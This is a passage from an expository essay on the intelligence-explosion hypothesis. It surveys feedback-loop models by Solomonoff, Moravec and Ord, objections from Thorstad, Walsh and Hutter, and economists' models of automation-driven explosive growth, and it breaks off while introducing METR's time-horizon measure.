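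The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis provides the support that Good's last step lacked. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

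Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replied that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next generation's increase larger than 10%. He argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat better than an average person at designing machines, yet Turing helped to create the computer.

The argument relies little on history. Chalmers noted that new computing products soon make old ones obsolete, which supports his "soon after" claim but doesn't give a rate of growth. He rejected hardware trends as a guide to when AI would arrive because he thought software was the main bottleneck. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

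He also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Suppose that some ability G, perhaps programming, lets a system build others with proportionately more of G, and that another ability H rises with it. If people can build a first system with more G than they have, then both G and H will explode. The outcome therefore depends on which abilities rise together. Better programming may well bring better scientific reasoning, but it is less clear that it would bring wisdom.

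### The first equations

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already put the feedback loop into equations. The best-known version of his model comes from later writers, including Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that AI systems do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so in this model computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

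The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is about money as well as speed. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that spending adds artificial researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Together, the equations give

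dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so for any positive R the community becomes infinite at a finite date.

Solomonoff measured time from the point when $100 million would buy ten thousand machines of human ability, which he took to equal the whole human community. He estimated from hardware costs that this would happen around 2025. The table gives his results for three values of R, with the spending and dates that follow from his assumptions.

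| Spending per year | R | Years to infinity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 | 4.62 | about 2030 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 11.11 | about 2036 |
| $1 million | 0.01 | 21.51 | about 2047 |

An exact solution gives waits about a tenth of a year shorter. A hundredfold increase in spending cuts the wait by a factor of less than five. Most of the growth comes at the end. At $10 million a year, the community takes more than five years to double, reaches ten times its original size after almost ten years, and a hundred times about a year later.

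Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down, but he still expected at least a hundredfold increase. He projected that the hardware equivalent of one brain would cost $10,000 in 2025, which was right to within about a factor of ten if Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is correct. But the machines of 2025 could not replace the whole community of computer scientists, so the predicted acceleration did not begin on schedule. Solomonoff had allowed for this, since he thought the general theory of problem solving that AI needed might take from one to fifty years to develop.

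In both this model and its popular version, computing initially improves at the historical rate described by Moore's law, and the mechanism then accelerates that improvement.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed how hard such an acceleration could be to see coming. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a fixed factor:

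V = e^W

If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V, and V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0. In his most realistic version, people and computers both contribute:

dW/dt = 1 + V

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

If people working alone would double computer speed every two years, then ten years before the singularity, with computers contributing to the research, speed is only 3% above the level people would have reached alone. Two years before, computers contribute as much research as people, and speed is twice that level. Five weeks before, it is about 31 times that level. A forecaster who relied on the trend would have seen nothing unusual until the last few years.

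Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He found that much weaker assumptions still produce a singularity. For example, if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is W². The growth equation then becomes dW/dt = W² + 1, whose solution still has a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any exponent above 1 produces one.

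In a mailing-list discussion, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because research would run into diminishing returns and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste part of their effort. Moravec's equations can't settle this objection, because they are based on an assumed relationship between computing power and discovery that nobody had measured.

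### Why the length of the loop matters

The models of Solomonoff and Moravec treat improvement as continuous. In his August 2026 paper, Ord examines what happens when improvement comes in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test each AI system before it can help build the next.

He begins with the continuous case, in which capability A grows at a speed f(A) that depends only on its current level. A small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

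t\* = ∫ dA/f(A)

with the integral running from the starting level to infinity. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1. If f(A) = A log(A), the total is infinite, which is why that rule gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. In continuous models, very few growth rules behave like this.

They become the normal case once the loop takes time. Ord compares it with the howl from a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound needs about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. If Aₙ is an AI system's capability after n rounds, then

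Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every round takes three months, 40 rounds fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after ten years, however fast f grows. The increase can still be enormous. If each round adds e^A and A starts at 1, A rises to 3.7, then 45, then about 3 × 10¹⁹ within nine months. The same reasoning applies when rounds vary in length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed minimum.

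A singularity therefore requires the rounds themselves to keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, and he proves that capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
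- The gains add up without limit, so that capability eventually passes every level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the Zeno condition, only finitely many rounds occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability remains finite. Without the boundlessness condition, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. Together the conditions are sufficient, because capability then passes every level within a finite time.

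Waits of two years, one year, six months and so on meet the Zeno condition, but generation times can approach zero without meeting it. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total grows without limit. After ten years there would have been about 12,000 rounds, and each new one would take about 43 minutes, but there would still be no singularity, even if every round multiplied capability a trillionfold.

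Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter. The times add up to about 101 years, so there is a singularity at that point, even if the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Very large gains can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly. A shrinking doubling time isn't enough either, because each round could add more than the last without getting any shorter.

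Ord concludes that a true singularity is much harder to achieve than the usual equations suggest. A new method of making chips can take decades to develop, and a better way of training a model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon reach its limit. Developers are very unlikely to bring all these times close to zero.

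### Four phases, ending in a ceiling

Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum before capability reaches its own limit. If each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth would go through four phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI at an exponential rate.
2. AI systems take over more of the research, the rounds get shorter, and growth becomes super-exponential.
3. The rounds can get no shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
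4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off like a logistic curve.

Suppose that each round doubles capability, that the first takes a year, and that every later round is 10% shorter than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter forever, capability would become infinite after ten years. A minimum length of one month removes this singularity, but the change is still extremely fast. Rounds reach the minimum after about nine years, when capability is 17 million times its starting level. Capability then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, until it nears the ceiling.

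The third phase depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain. If each brought the same absolute gain, growth would become linear. Ord finds a constant percentage gain plausible but doesn't derive it, so the four phases describe one possible course of events and don't follow from the theorem.

An intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord suggests that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might each impose a lower ceiling. If so, the explosion would not produce the all-knowing machine that some writers imagine, and two explosions might end at different levels.

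### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Vanderbilt University philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they predict. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will then grow exponentially or faster until it is orders of magnitude greater than an average person's. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

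One of Thorstad's main objections is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and companies sustained Moore's law only by greatly increasing the resources they put into research. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it.

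This is most damaging to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expressed the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. To get hyperbolic growth, he supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. That would mean improvement gets easier as systems improve. The chip industry's record indicates the opposite, so Bostrom misread the historical trend on which his argument for the fastest growth relied.

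Ord describes a way in which growth could still accelerate. Suppose that A is the efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people. Doubling A then also doubles the amount of research labour that the same computers provide. Economists' equations for this case reduce to

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps, allowing for duplicated work. If λ is larger than β, growth is super-exponential even though ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad's objection may still hold, but that depends on the relative sizes of λ and β, which we can't infer from a general pattern of diminishing returns.

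Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If computers could do nine-tenths of a task instantly but the rest took as long as before, the whole task would go only ten times faster. The minimum generation time in Ord's paper is a bottleneck of this kind. But Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI progress into each year. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against an infinite value than against radical change. Much the same is true of Thorstad's physical constraints, such as the heat that densely packed transistors produce. They limit today's chips long before the ultimate limits of computing do, but they don't show that progress must stop near the human level.

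Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He asks advocates to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

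Recent AI results bear directly on this challenge. One candidate measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord writes that it has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster, though he warns that it covers a fairly narrow range of tasks. The same results are much weaker evidence about whether ideas are getting harder to find, because companies have also been using far more computing each year to train leading models, and rapid progress could reflect these rapidly growing inputs.

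Thorstad is also right that Chalmers's comparison with Turing is weak evidence. It concerns a single moment at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and Turing stood out more for his design ability than for his general intelligence. Chalmers notes that the proportionality thesis needs to hold only until machines reach superintelligence, and only for some types of system. That makes the thesis easier to defend, but it would still need support across dozens of successive improvements.

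### Getting better at a task and getting better at learning

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) raised a different objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow, because being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this had not helped them improve how they learned; people had made those improvements. Humans also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners in general.

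AI progress has weakened this objection more than any other. Ord reports that by 2026, AI systems had found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. Skills that developers trained for other purposes, especially programming, have proved useful for AI research. The feedback loop in Good's argument therefore exists, at least in part. Whether each round makes the next one faster or larger depends on how much AI speeds up research and on what happens to the work that people still have to do.

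Walsh also raises diminishing returns, pointing out that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a system can improve itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence. Ord's boundlessness condition fails in this case. Gains that shrink more slowly can meet the condition but still add up very slowly. If a system gains 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, it eventually passes every level, but it needs 83 rounds to gain 5 and about 12,000 to gain 10. That would not be an explosion unless the rounds were very short.

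Another objection, made by Walsh, is that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence. Walsh borrows an example from Vinge, who doubted that a thousand years of experience would give a dog's mind any human insight, however fast it ran. This is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips to be enough, but it is weaker against Solomonoff's model, in which the machines can already do research as well as people. A researcher who did a year's work in a week would speed up progress without being any cleverer.

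Walsh sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point, and thinks advocates assume their conclusion when they suppose that people are clever enough to start the process. Chalmers's argument from evolution is a partial answer, since evolution produced human minds without any intelligence of its own. He also allows that a system below human intelligence could start the loop if it were good enough at improving itself. Recent AI fits this possibility, because systems already contribute to AI research while lacking some human abilities.

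Finally, Walsh notes that even exponential progress is not enough to solve some problems. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Other problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. He acknowledges that AI systems often use shortcuts that work well in practice, though these have limits too. The objection shows that a superintelligence could not do everything, but it does not rule out one far more capable than people.

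### What exactly would explode

Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, accepts most of Chalmers's argument but questions what an explosion would consist of. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), he imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. If everything in their world sped up equally, they would notice no change, because each of their days would contain as many thoughts as before. People outside would see the activity accelerate until they could no longer follow it. The minds would also have good reason to compress their data, and because perfectly compressed data looks like random noise, outsiders might no longer recognise the machines' activity as intelligent. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

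This is a problem for the early equations, which describe computing speed and the amount of research labour. Ord makes a similar point about recent economic models, in which the efficiency of AI systems explodes, not their intelligence. A million copies of an average researcher would transform science, but they would not be a superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.

Chalmers avoids part of the difficulty by measuring intelligence through behaviour. People might not understand how a machine designed a drug, but they could still test whether the drug worked. They could also give each new generation of machines problems that the previous generation couldn't solve. The software minds might notice a change too, because the world outside their computers would seem to slow down.

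The visibility of an explosion also depends on its direction. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer, from an outward one, in which computers of fixed quality take over more and more matter. An inward explosion could become incomprehensible to outsiders without harming them. In an outward explosion, the machines would compete with people for resources, and people would notice even if they didn't understand what the machines were computing.

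## Economists' models of automation and explosive growth

The effects of an intelligence explosion would still have to spread through the rest of the economy, and growth economists have tried to work out how much extra output would follow. Whether a singularity occurs in their models depends on a few parameters, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find and how easily machines can replace human labor. The models allow for much faster growth than most economists forecast. They often produce a finite-time singularity once machines can do every task, but seldom while some essential tasks still need people.

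### Jones's law for ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, A, which much later work uses. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ reflects how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, as when two teams chase the same discovery. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers produces only 68% more progress. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement in technology takes more work than the last.

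Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls towards zero as A rises. Growth stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers / β

If λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year.

In Kremer's model, growth accelerated because better technology supported more people, who then had more ideas. Jones's law has no such feedback, because the number of researchers depends on population growth, which technology no longer drives. AI could restore the feedback by letting companies build researchers.

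Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues measured the decline in research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of the chip figures that Thorstad cites. They found that research effort in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth fell, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. With λ set to 1, they estimated β at about 3 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for computer chips. Research productivity fell at a similar rate in both cases, but chips improved far more, so each doubling of their performance made the next one only slightly harder.

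The estimate for the whole economy is probably too high, because productivity statistics miss much of what research achieves, such as longer lives. But even if β were much lower, a fixed number of human researchers couldn't keep technology growing at a steady rate.

### When a tenth of the work still needs people

The tenfold limit in Thorstad's bottleneck example can also apply to a whole economy. Suppose one unit of output takes 100 hours of work, 10 of them on tasks that only people can do. If machines make the other 90 hours of work free and instant, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, the same 100 hours produce ten units. Output has risen tenfold, and better machines can't raise it further.

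The table shows what happens on the way there.

| Speed-up of the 90 hours | Output | Share of working time on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 2-fold | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10-fold | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100-fold | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

The last column shows why tasks that resist automation come to dominate costs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Farming became so productive that food now takes a small share of rich countries' spending, while services that depend on people's time take a growing share. Computer scientists call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law. A reader raised it in a comment on John Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post about Kurzweil.

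The tenfold limit depends on two assumptions. Workers must be able to move to the remaining tasks, and if none of them could, output wouldn't rise at all. The example also assumes that every unit of output needs the tasks in fixed proportions. Economists measure how far production can depart from fixed proportions by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero in the example. It is higher if people can make do with less of what is scarce by using more of what has become cheap. For any σ below 1, the limit becomes

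10^(1/(1 − σ))

The limit is a hundredfold increase when σ is 0.5 and a hundred-thousandfold increase when σ is 0.8. There is no limit when σ is 1 or more. We therefore can't infer much about the limit on growth from the share of tasks that machines can't do, unless we also know how easily other tasks can substitute for them.

### When automation leads to a singularity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years. They begin with an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. A single wave of automation makes this economy richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

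If people instead automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy settles into steady exponential growth. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year is enough for growth of 2% a year. In one simulation, the share of tasks left to people approaches zero, but workers still receive about two-thirds of all income because their tasks remain essential and expensive. Even almost complete automation might therefore only keep growth at its present rate.

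The result changes once machines can do every task in the production of goods. Output is then technology multiplied by the stock of machines, and the economy can build more machines out of its output. Ignoring wear and tear, its growth rate is

g + sA

where g is the growth rate of technology and s is the share of output that people reinvest. If g is 2% and sA starts at 5%, the economy grows by 7% a year at first and 12% a year after 35 years, when A has doubled. Growth keeps rising without limit, but output is finite at every date.

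Automating all research can have a stronger effect. With machines, K, in place of researchers and λ at 1, Jones's law becomes

dA/dt = δKA^(1 − β)

Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which improve technology further. Aghion and his co-authors show that output becomes infinite at a finite date if β is below 1, even if people still produce all the goods.

They also show that a singularity doesn't require complete automation if σ is exactly 1, in which case each task keeps a fixed share of spending however cheap it becomes. If machines do a share a of production tasks and a share b of research tasks, and output is proportional to technology, their condition for a singularity is

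b > β(1 − a)

The table gives some examples.

| β | Share of production tasks automated | Share of research tasks needed for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | more than 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | more than 25% |
| 3 | none | impossible |
| 3 | 80% | more than 60% |
| 3 | all | any share above zero |

The last step of the printed proof is wrong, as Jones notes on his own copy, but the economist Phil Trammell has since supplied a correct one.

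The condition helps in judging the common objection that AI would run out of good ideas just as people do. Aghion and his colleagues compare research to fishing, and point out that better fishermen don't change what is in the pond. With β at 3, the objection holds if people still produce the goods. If machines produce them too, the number of machine researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find, so the growing difficulty delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

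Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the singularity. If σ is below 1 and some essential task improves slowly, that task eventually determines how fast the economy grows, even if machines do it. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are limited by thermodynamics. A superintelligence might get round many such constraints by finding different ways to produce the same thing, but it would still be bound by the laws of physics.

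Aghion and colleagues add that innovation could slow down or stop if companies lose their incentive to pay for research. Companies fund research because an invention earns money until a better one replaces it. If machines speed up one stage of research so much that replacements arrive almost at once, companies have no reason to pay the people still needed at another stage. This reasoning applies to research funded by private companies, and governments or prizes could pay for it instead.

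### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, looked for signs that economic growth had begun to accelerate towards a singularity. He argued that whether it does depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, faster computers eventually stop contributing to growth. If it is above 1, production shifts towards computers and growth accelerates.

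In his main simulation, the number of workers is constant, machines become 10% more productive every year and σ is 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades and goes off the chart after about 70 years. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. Wage growth also rises, reaching 200% a year by year 80, while workers' share of income falls towards zero.

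Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. In American data on 89 types of spending since 1929, such goods tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production, using data up to about 2015. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. His simulation reaches that rate when capital receives about 80% of income.

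| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between labour and capital is above 1 | close to 1, too uncertain to tell | ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth is rising | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, well below its 1950s peak | negative | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive | about 100 years |
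| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | negative | |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | rising, mainly through intellectual property such as software | positive | over 100 years |
| Statistics hide rapid productivity growth | no broad surge in industries that use the technology | negative | |

The estimate of a hundred years for capital's share is rounded up. In the text, Nordhaus projects that the share will reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the version he published in 2021, also gives his conclusion as not before 2100.

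The negative result on productivity growth still held in late November 2026, according to the economist Justin Wolfers, who wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026) that he was "still waiting for AI's productivity boom".

These tests are better at showing that a singularity hasn't begun than at estimating when one might. In Nordhaus's simulation, as in Moravec's equations, past growth gives little warning of the take-off. Capital's share of income should rise earlier, but he projected it in a straight line. If his model is right, machines accumulate faster as growth speeds up, so the share would probably reach 80% sooner than he projected. His dates also assume that computers replace labour gradually, as they did before 2015, but a system that could suddenly do most jobs would change σ itself.

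### The case for explosive growth

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments about whether automation could cause explosive growth. They define explosive growth as growth at ten times the historical rate, or about 30% a year for the world economy. *The limits to explosive growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that growth at that rate would double output every two to three years.

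Erdil and Besiroglu's most general argument for explosive growth is based on returns to scale. Twice as many factories and workers can produce about twice as much, and better technology adds to that. Growth doesn't explode in an ordinary economy because people can't manufacture more workers. If AI can do human jobs, people can manufacture AI workers, and standard growth models then often predict explosive growth.

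Growth could also be explosive without any new ideas. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, including its tools, and adds $100,000 to output each year. If a tenth of the machines wear out every year and people reinvest 40% of output in new ones, the machine workforce grows by 30% a year. This calculation assumes that supplies of energy, land and materials grow as fast as the machine workforce and that each extra machine is as useful as the first. Erdil and Besiroglu add that rapid automation can produce a burst of very fast growth even if it later stops. In the bottleneck example, where output can rise at most tenfold, it could still grow by 26% a year for ten years.

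"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence isn't justified. Regulation, physical bottlenecks and the time it takes to automate work could all prevent it. In its critique, FAI describes the review as useful as a thought experiment but limited in method.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu argues that such an acceleration has precedents. Growth sped up greatly after people began farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and several countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Their record shows that construction, training and regulation need not limit a whole economy to growth of 2% or 3%. It doesn't show that the richest countries could grow as fast, because the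 countries catching up could copy existing technology. Clancy replies that a model's simplifications may be harmless in ordinary times but badly wrong when economists apply the model to a situation it wasn't built for.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the bottleneck argument to explain why past automation didn't cause explosive growth. They call tasks that hold back the rest of the economy "weak links". In key American industries, they found that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which keep improving. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports that automation accounts for around half of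 past growth.

The figures are still provisional. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different measure. But the qualitative result fits the history of computing well. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and in a weak-link economy even unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% if nothing else changed.

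Jones and Tonetti then let AI automate both production and research in a model of the future. The results vary widely with the assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a projection in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, which applies something like Moore's law to every automated task, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

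Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses research as an example. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate substantially only after AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links. In the published version, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he writes that growth might then exceed 5% a year, compared with about 2% per person over the past 150 years. According to a note there, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic from June 2026, after finishing the paper.

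Weak links may also make AI dangerous sooner. A chain fails if one link breaks, so an AI system that excels only at hacking could help someone cripple the financial system long before AI transforms the economy.

The weak-links argument is a strong reason not to expect growth to jump as soon as AI excels at a few tasks, but it is less useful for predicting the date of an explosion. Earlier machines could do only narrow kinds of work, so many weak links always remained. We can't infer from the history of computing how long the last ones would remain if AI could learn almost any cognitive task and control capable robots.

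### Double-digit growth within 15 years

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas responded to forecasts from the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested economic growth of 10% to 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, had advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

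They suggest first thinking about how much richer people will be, and then choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6%. At the second rate, output would be a hundred times as large after 30 years. This is a useful check on casual forecasts, though it doesn't show that the larger numbers are impossible.

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, because automation removes labour as a bottleneck. They argue that it would happen in practice only if all of the following held:

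- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of on scarce materials or services that they want from other people.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively.

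The list makes double-digit growth look harder to reach than it is in some models, because not every model requires every condition. In the machine-worker example, growth reaches 30% without any progress in technology, so explosive research isn't always necessary. The first two conditions are much harder to avoid. Weak links also matter most for these two, because people may keep paying for human teachers, carers and performers even when machines could do the work.

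Moll and Imas have publicised a bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year up to and including 2033. The bet is cautious, because annual growth of 12% would contradict their article but still fall below the bet's threshold.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less over AI than over the beliefs they start from. Moll and Imas, for example, already accept the rapid progress in AI that industry forecasters emphasise, so further impressive results in mathematics or programming are unlikely to change their minds. Evidence that AI was spreading quickly through construction, health care and other slow-changing industries would be more relevant.

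### Quiggin's elasticity of demand for computation

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues that the future depends on how people respond as computing gets cheaper. If its price falls by 1% and people buy 2% more of it, the elasticity of demand is about 2, and total spending on computing rises. If they buy only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5 and spending falls. More generally, if ε is the elasticity and stays constant, then

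spending on computing ∝ price^(1 − ε)

A price that halves every two years falls about a thousandfold in 20 years. Over that period, spending rises 5.6-fold if ε is 1.25 and falls by 82% if ε is 0.75.

Quiggin argued in 2005 that if the elasticity is below 1, computers will go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth will fade away. If it is above 1, computing will take over a growing share of the economy, and each industry it takes over will start improving at the rate of Moore's law. His example was communications, where the rate of technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990. He called stable growth of about 3% a year a knife-edge, because it continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. He thought the elasticity was slightly above 1 at the time.

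In *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), Quiggin reposted his review of Kurzweil's book after reading a discussion of Moll and Imas's article. He returned to the argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (November 2026), writing that the price of AI computing is falling and demand is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to repay the companies that build data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could take over the economy. Otherwise, AI might transform fields such as programming and mathematics while leaving much of the economy unchanged. Society would still benefit, but most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. Quiggin finds the second outcome a little more plausible at present, citing a chart that suggests spending on AI use has levelled off.

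An advantage of Quiggin's argument is that economists can observe prices and spending years before any effect on growth appears. A few months of flat spending is weak evidence, though, because a price cut can temporarily reduce spending before customers find new uses. The elasticity also depends on what computers can do. Cheaper computing would once have done little for someone who needed a contract reviewed or a program written, but people now buy it for both. If AI learns to do many more jobs, demand could rise sharply even though its past elasticity was close to 1. If AI can't do the jobs that people most want done, companies could lose a great deal of money on the machines even if they work as promised.

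## Forecasts from measured AI progress and automated AI research

Quiggin's argument leaves open how soon AI could do most of the jobs people want done. Some forecasters measure what AI systems can do now, extend the trend, and factor in AI speeding up AI research. In November 2026 one such group, the AI Futures Project, concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Public measurements support its view that progress is very fast. The 2027 date has weaker support because it relies heavily on evidence from a single company, and most of that evidence is secret.

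### METR's time horizon

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, h the time horizon and b the steepness of the curve, then

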